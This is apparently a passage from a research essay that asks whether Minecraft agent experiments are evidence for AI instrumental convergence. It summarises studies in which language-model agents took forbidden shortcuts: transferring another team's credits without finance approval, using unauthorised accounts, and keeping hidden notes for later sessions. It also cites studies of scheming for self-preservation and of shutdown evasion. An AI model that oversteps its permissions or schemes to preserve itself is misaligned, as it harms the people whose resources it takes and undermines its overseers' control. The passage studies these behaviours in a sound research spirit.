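These updates treat Minecraft as though it were the real world. The transfer weight, *w*, corrects for that. It is the probability that Minecraft behaviour reflects the same causes that would operate outside the game. If it does, the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 apply. If it doesn't, a surplus is equally probable whether the real-world claim is true or false, and this common probability is the background rate, *b*. The probability of a surplus is then

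*w* × 0.5 + (1 − *w*) × *b* if the claim is true, and

*w* × 0.2 + (1 − *w*) × *b* if it is false.

With *w* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.35, these come to 0.395 and 0.305. The ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.3, so a surplus moves credence from 0.50 to 0.56. The absence of a surplus moves it to 0.47. Someone who began at 0.90 would go to 0.92 on seeing a surplus, and someone who began at 0.10 would go to 0.13. The same calculation for other weights gives:

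| Transfer weight | Likelihood ratio of a surplus | Credence after a surplus | Credence after no surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 2.04 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The background rate of surpluses matters too, because language models are trained on a lot of text about players with full chests. If that training alone made a surplus 90% likely, seeing one would move credence only to 0.53.

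One way to set a weight is to estimate, for each of the four differences, the probability that the link between usefulness and gathering still holds despite it. Someone might assign 0.9 for the designed dependency graph, 0.7 for abundance, 0.8 for the lack of owners and 0.6 for short horizons. If these are independent, the weight is their product, about 0.30. The conflict claim needs a separate weight, because behavior in an empty forest is such weak evidence of how agents treat owners. Replacing the 0.8 with 0.2 lowers the weight to about 0.08. With the other numbers unchanged, a surplus in that forest would move a credence of 0.50 in the conflict claim to 0.52.

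### Lessons from artificial black holes

Philosophers of physics have argued over whether a weight like this can be above zero. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, but it would be far too faint for astronomers to detect. Experimenters have therefore built systems in which a fluid flows faster than sound, so sound can't escape past a certain point. At least one experimenter has reported the equivalent of Hawking's radiation there.

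*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) proves that such experiments can raise credence that real black holes emit Hawking radiation. The experiments are evidence about black holes because the models of both systems rest on a shared assumption, in this case that physics at the smallest scales hardly affects the radiation. The results don't change our credence if we have no reason to accept the shared assumption, or if we were already certain of it. For Minecraft and the real world, the shared assumption is that agents gather a resource because it is easy to get and useful for their goals.

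They also prove that we learn less from an analogue the more confident we already are of the physics that governs it. That is one reason why an agent gathering wood on its way to a diamond, which everyone expected, is such poor evidence of real-world instrumental convergence.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reject the whole approach. An experiment on a fluid can confirm that anything the model describes accurately will radiate. But the point in dispute is whether the model describes real black holes, and the experiment can't confirm that because it assumes it. Applied to Minecraft, the objection would be that we can transfer the result only by assuming that agents elsewhere respond to usefulness in the same way, which is most of what the pursuit claim says. The weight would then be zero. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is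 so special about analogue simulations?*, reply that these inferences are ordinary arguments from analogy of the kind Hesse described, and can confirm a hypothesis as other such arguments do.

Crowther and colleagues limit their argument to targets that nobody can examine directly. Researchers can examine today's AI agents outside games, so they can check whether an agent behaves the same way elsewhere as it does in Minecraft and adjust how much weight they give the Minecraft results. They can't do this for future systems much more capable than any that exist, so the objection still mostly applies to claims about those systems.

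More runs don't make up for a low weight. A thousand runs can establish beyond doubt that agents gather surplus wood in Minecraft without showing whether the causes carry over to the real world. If the 0.5 and 0.2 are the probabilities of that general finding, credence can't rise above 0.56, however many runs support it. Different kinds of analogue help more, though Dardashti and colleagues find that their combined support also levels off short of certainty. With a weight of 0.3 and a background rate of one half, even a perfect Minecraft test, whose result was certain if the pursuit claim were true and impossible if it were false, would raise credence only from 0.50 to 0.65.

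### Five observations and three claims

The table below gives rough weights for five possible observations. "Negligible" means a likelihood ratio within about 5% of 1, "weak" means a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, and "moderate" means a factor of 1.5 to 3.

| Observation | Seen so far? | Usefulness claim | Pursuit claim | Conflict claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent collects wood on the way to a diamond | Routinely | None | Negligible | None |
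| Agent collects wood for a boat when it could have swum | No controlled test | None | Weak, for | None |
| Agent collects more wood than its task needs | Mostly through habit, caution or design | None | Weak, for | Weak, for |
| Capable agent swims although a boat would clearly help | No controlled test | None | Moderate, against | Weak, against |
| Agent takes a neighbour's wood with free trees nearby | Only in anecdotes | None | Negligible | Moderate, for |

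The usefulness column is empty because that claim depends on facts about real resources, not on how agents behave.

The second and fourth rows describe the same experiment with opposite results. Suppose a capable agent builds the helpful boat with probability 0.95 if the pursuit claim is true and 0.70 if it is false. With a transfer weight of 0.3 and a background rate of 0.825, building the boat raises credence from 0.50 to 0.52, while swimming lowers it to 0.39.

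The conflict column is the least certain. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for their conjecture about taking resources from others, so we can't use it to estimate how probable theft is. The last row has a moderate weight only because the experiment adds an owner to the world, and the lack of an owner is the main reason for the very low weight.

### Office work with a forbidden shortcut

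Researchers have also looked for instrumental behaviour in language-model agents outside games, where results should count for more as evidence about the real world. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave agents seven computing tasks of the sort a remote assistant might handle. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The official route is to scale down services and request an extension, but a tool in the workspace can move credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could get a higher quota for graphics processors through an account it isn't supposed to use.

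They ran each task in eight versions with ten models, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. These are the results for six of the versions, with 210 runs each:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
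| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rule on the shortcut left vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The fourth and fifth rows come closest to testing whether agents gather something because it is useful. Permission was the same in both, but agents almost never used the shortcut when it no longer helped. If usefulness made no difference and the runs were independent, a split as uneven as 17 to 1 would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. The runs weren't fully independent, because the same few models and tasks produced most of the cases. The contrast is still better evidence for an instrumental cause than wood gathering in diamond tasks, however much wood the agents collect.

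The low overall rate is evidence mainly against the conflict claim, at least for these models. It is weaker evidence about the pursuit claim, because agents finished nearly 99% of the tasks when the official route was open, so they seldom needed anything more. In several tasks, the official route itself included requesting more time or quota, which is an unobjectionable way to seek resources.

Necessity had the largest effect. Agents usually tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when it stalled. When 500 credits were missing, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. In a follow-up with a blocked route, the two Gemini models took the shortcut 13 times in 18. This fell to 4 in 18 when the researchers added a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking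 the rules. Letting the agents finish by recording the obstacle had the same effect.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded what agents did but not why, so they say their results don't by themselves confirm instrumental convergence. The tasks were short, with no real users and no lasting consequences. Some of the shortcuts, such as keeping hidden notes for a later session, have little to do with resources.

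The low rate fits a study that Elstner summarises, in which agents in four realistic settings had chances to scheme to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. The scheming rate was close to zero, except for one Gemini model that reached 3% in one setting. Prompts that the researchers wrote to encourage agency could produce high rates, but wording taken from real agent products rarely did.

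### Sixteen versions of one model

If agents learn to pursue useful means through reinforcement learning, the behaviour ought to grow as that training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers released versions saved during training. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

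The researchers put the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of the model. The prompts covered six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and deceiving people. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
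| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell below where it began. Thirteen prompts that drew an instrumental answer at the first stage did not at the last, and three changed the other way. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared only the first and last stages, and the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

These rates are based on the model's written answers rather than its actions. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only about 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is especially doubtful. The abstract and the results section give different p-values for the fall in the smaller model (0.015 and 0.009), though both are below the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the six categories is resource acquisition as such.

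Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training a model by checking its answers to mathematics problems gives it little reason to seek resources or protect itself. Their results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases instrumental behaviour. If they are right about the cause, though, the results are much weaker evidence about environments like Minecraft, where an agent often has to gather resources before it can earn its reward.

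### What a game can still add

If an office experiment deserved a transfer weight of 0.8, a result with the same underlying probabilities as the surplus example would move credence from 0.50 to 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Minecraft. A later, independent Minecraft result would then raise credence to 0.73. The increase would be smaller if both experiments used the same language model, because one quirk of that model could explain both results.

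Minecraft's main advantage is that researchers can watch an agent accumulate resources in it. An office agent that takes 500 credits has taken what it was short of, and the run ends soon after. In a Minecraft world, researchers can give an agent dozens of unrelated goals over many hours, count every log it keeps, and change which resources are useful by editing a recipe. They can also let it rob a neighbour without real harm. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call for longer time horizons and more kinds of task, and Minecraft can easily provide both.

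A drawback of Minecraft is that the agent almost certainly knows it is in a game. By contrast, *Instrumental Choices* searched its transcripts and found only 11 runs in which a model clearly recognised that it might be facing a test, though models may have noticed in other runs without writing it down.

### A test with sixteen conditions

The most useful Minecraft experiment would vary all four differences at once. Two settings for each give sixteen combinations:

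| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Ordinary, so wood is the key material | Clay replaces wood in every recipe |
| Scarcity | Plenty of the key material, no rival | A small supply that a rival also uses |
| Ownership | The nearest supply belongs to nobody | The nearest supply belongs to a player who is offline, with a free one a minute farther away |
| Episode length | 15 minutes and one goal | Ten hours and a series of goals |

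The goals would be a boat, a bed, a furnace and a walk to a hilltop, and the instructions for each would not mention materials. Researchers should give the agent the current recipes, because the altered-recipe experiments showed that language models are much better at using new rules than at discovering them. They should also tell the agent how long the run will last. Yi and colleagues withheld the time limit from their agents, which is reasonable in a test of searching, but an agent can't plan for a time limit it doesn't know. Researchers would need to record where each item came from, since agents can take things from village chests.

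Another part of Yi and colleagues' method would make the comparisons fairer. They ran each pair of conditions in the same ten starting worlds and took the difference within each world, so a lucky start beside a forest helped both conditions equally. If a factor had no effect, the chance that all ten differences would favor the same condition is 2 in 1,024.

Four views of why agents gather predict different results:

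| View | Trees, when recipes need clay | Surplus in short runs | Surplus in long runs with a rival | Neighbour's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seek what is useful (pursuit claim) | Leaves them | Almost none | Large | No firm prediction |
| Agents gather from habit | Keeps cutting | Some | About the same per hour | Uses whatever is nearest |
| Agents collect only what the task requires | Leaves them | None | None | At most what the task requires |
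| Agents take from others beyond their need (conflict claim) | Leaves them | Almost none | Large | Empties it despite the free supply |

Varying one factor at a time would miss the most important pattern, the combined effect of a rival and a long run. By the rule for surplus wood, *pL* > *c*, a rival gives an agent no reason to stockpile unless the agent has later tasks, so the pursuit claim predicts a large surplus only in the four of the sixteen conditions with both a rival and a long run. In the four long runs without a rival, an agent might keep a few spare pieces to avoid another trip. In the eight short runs, it should keep almost none. Habit would show most clearly in the eight conditions where recipes need clay. The predictions of the conflict and pursuit claims differ most in the two conditions with a rival, a long run and an owner, so researchers who care most about the conflict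 claim should run those two more often.

Suppose the full pattern that the pursuit claim predicts has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. With a transfer weight of 0.3 and a background rate of 0.35, finding that pattern would raise credence in the claim from 0.50 to 0.61. It would also be a reason to raise the transfer weight, because agents' gathering would have responded to scarcity and time as a cost-benefit rule predicts, which would address two of the main reasons for doubt. With a weight of 0.6, credence would instead rise to 0.71.

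With ten worlds, the short runs would take 80 hours of game time per model and the long ones 800. Researchers could first try parts of the design more cheaply in other environments. *BiPACE* (2026) uses TextCraft, a text-only crafting game that lists its recipes in the prompt and lets the agent fetch any quantity of a raw material with one command. TextCraft would suit the change from wood to clay, but it couldn't test scarcity. *COOP²* (2026) uses a Minecraft-like world in which several agents gather and share resources. That world would be better for adding a rival, but researchers would need to raise its limit on how much an agent can carry, which would otherwise cap the surplus they want to measure.
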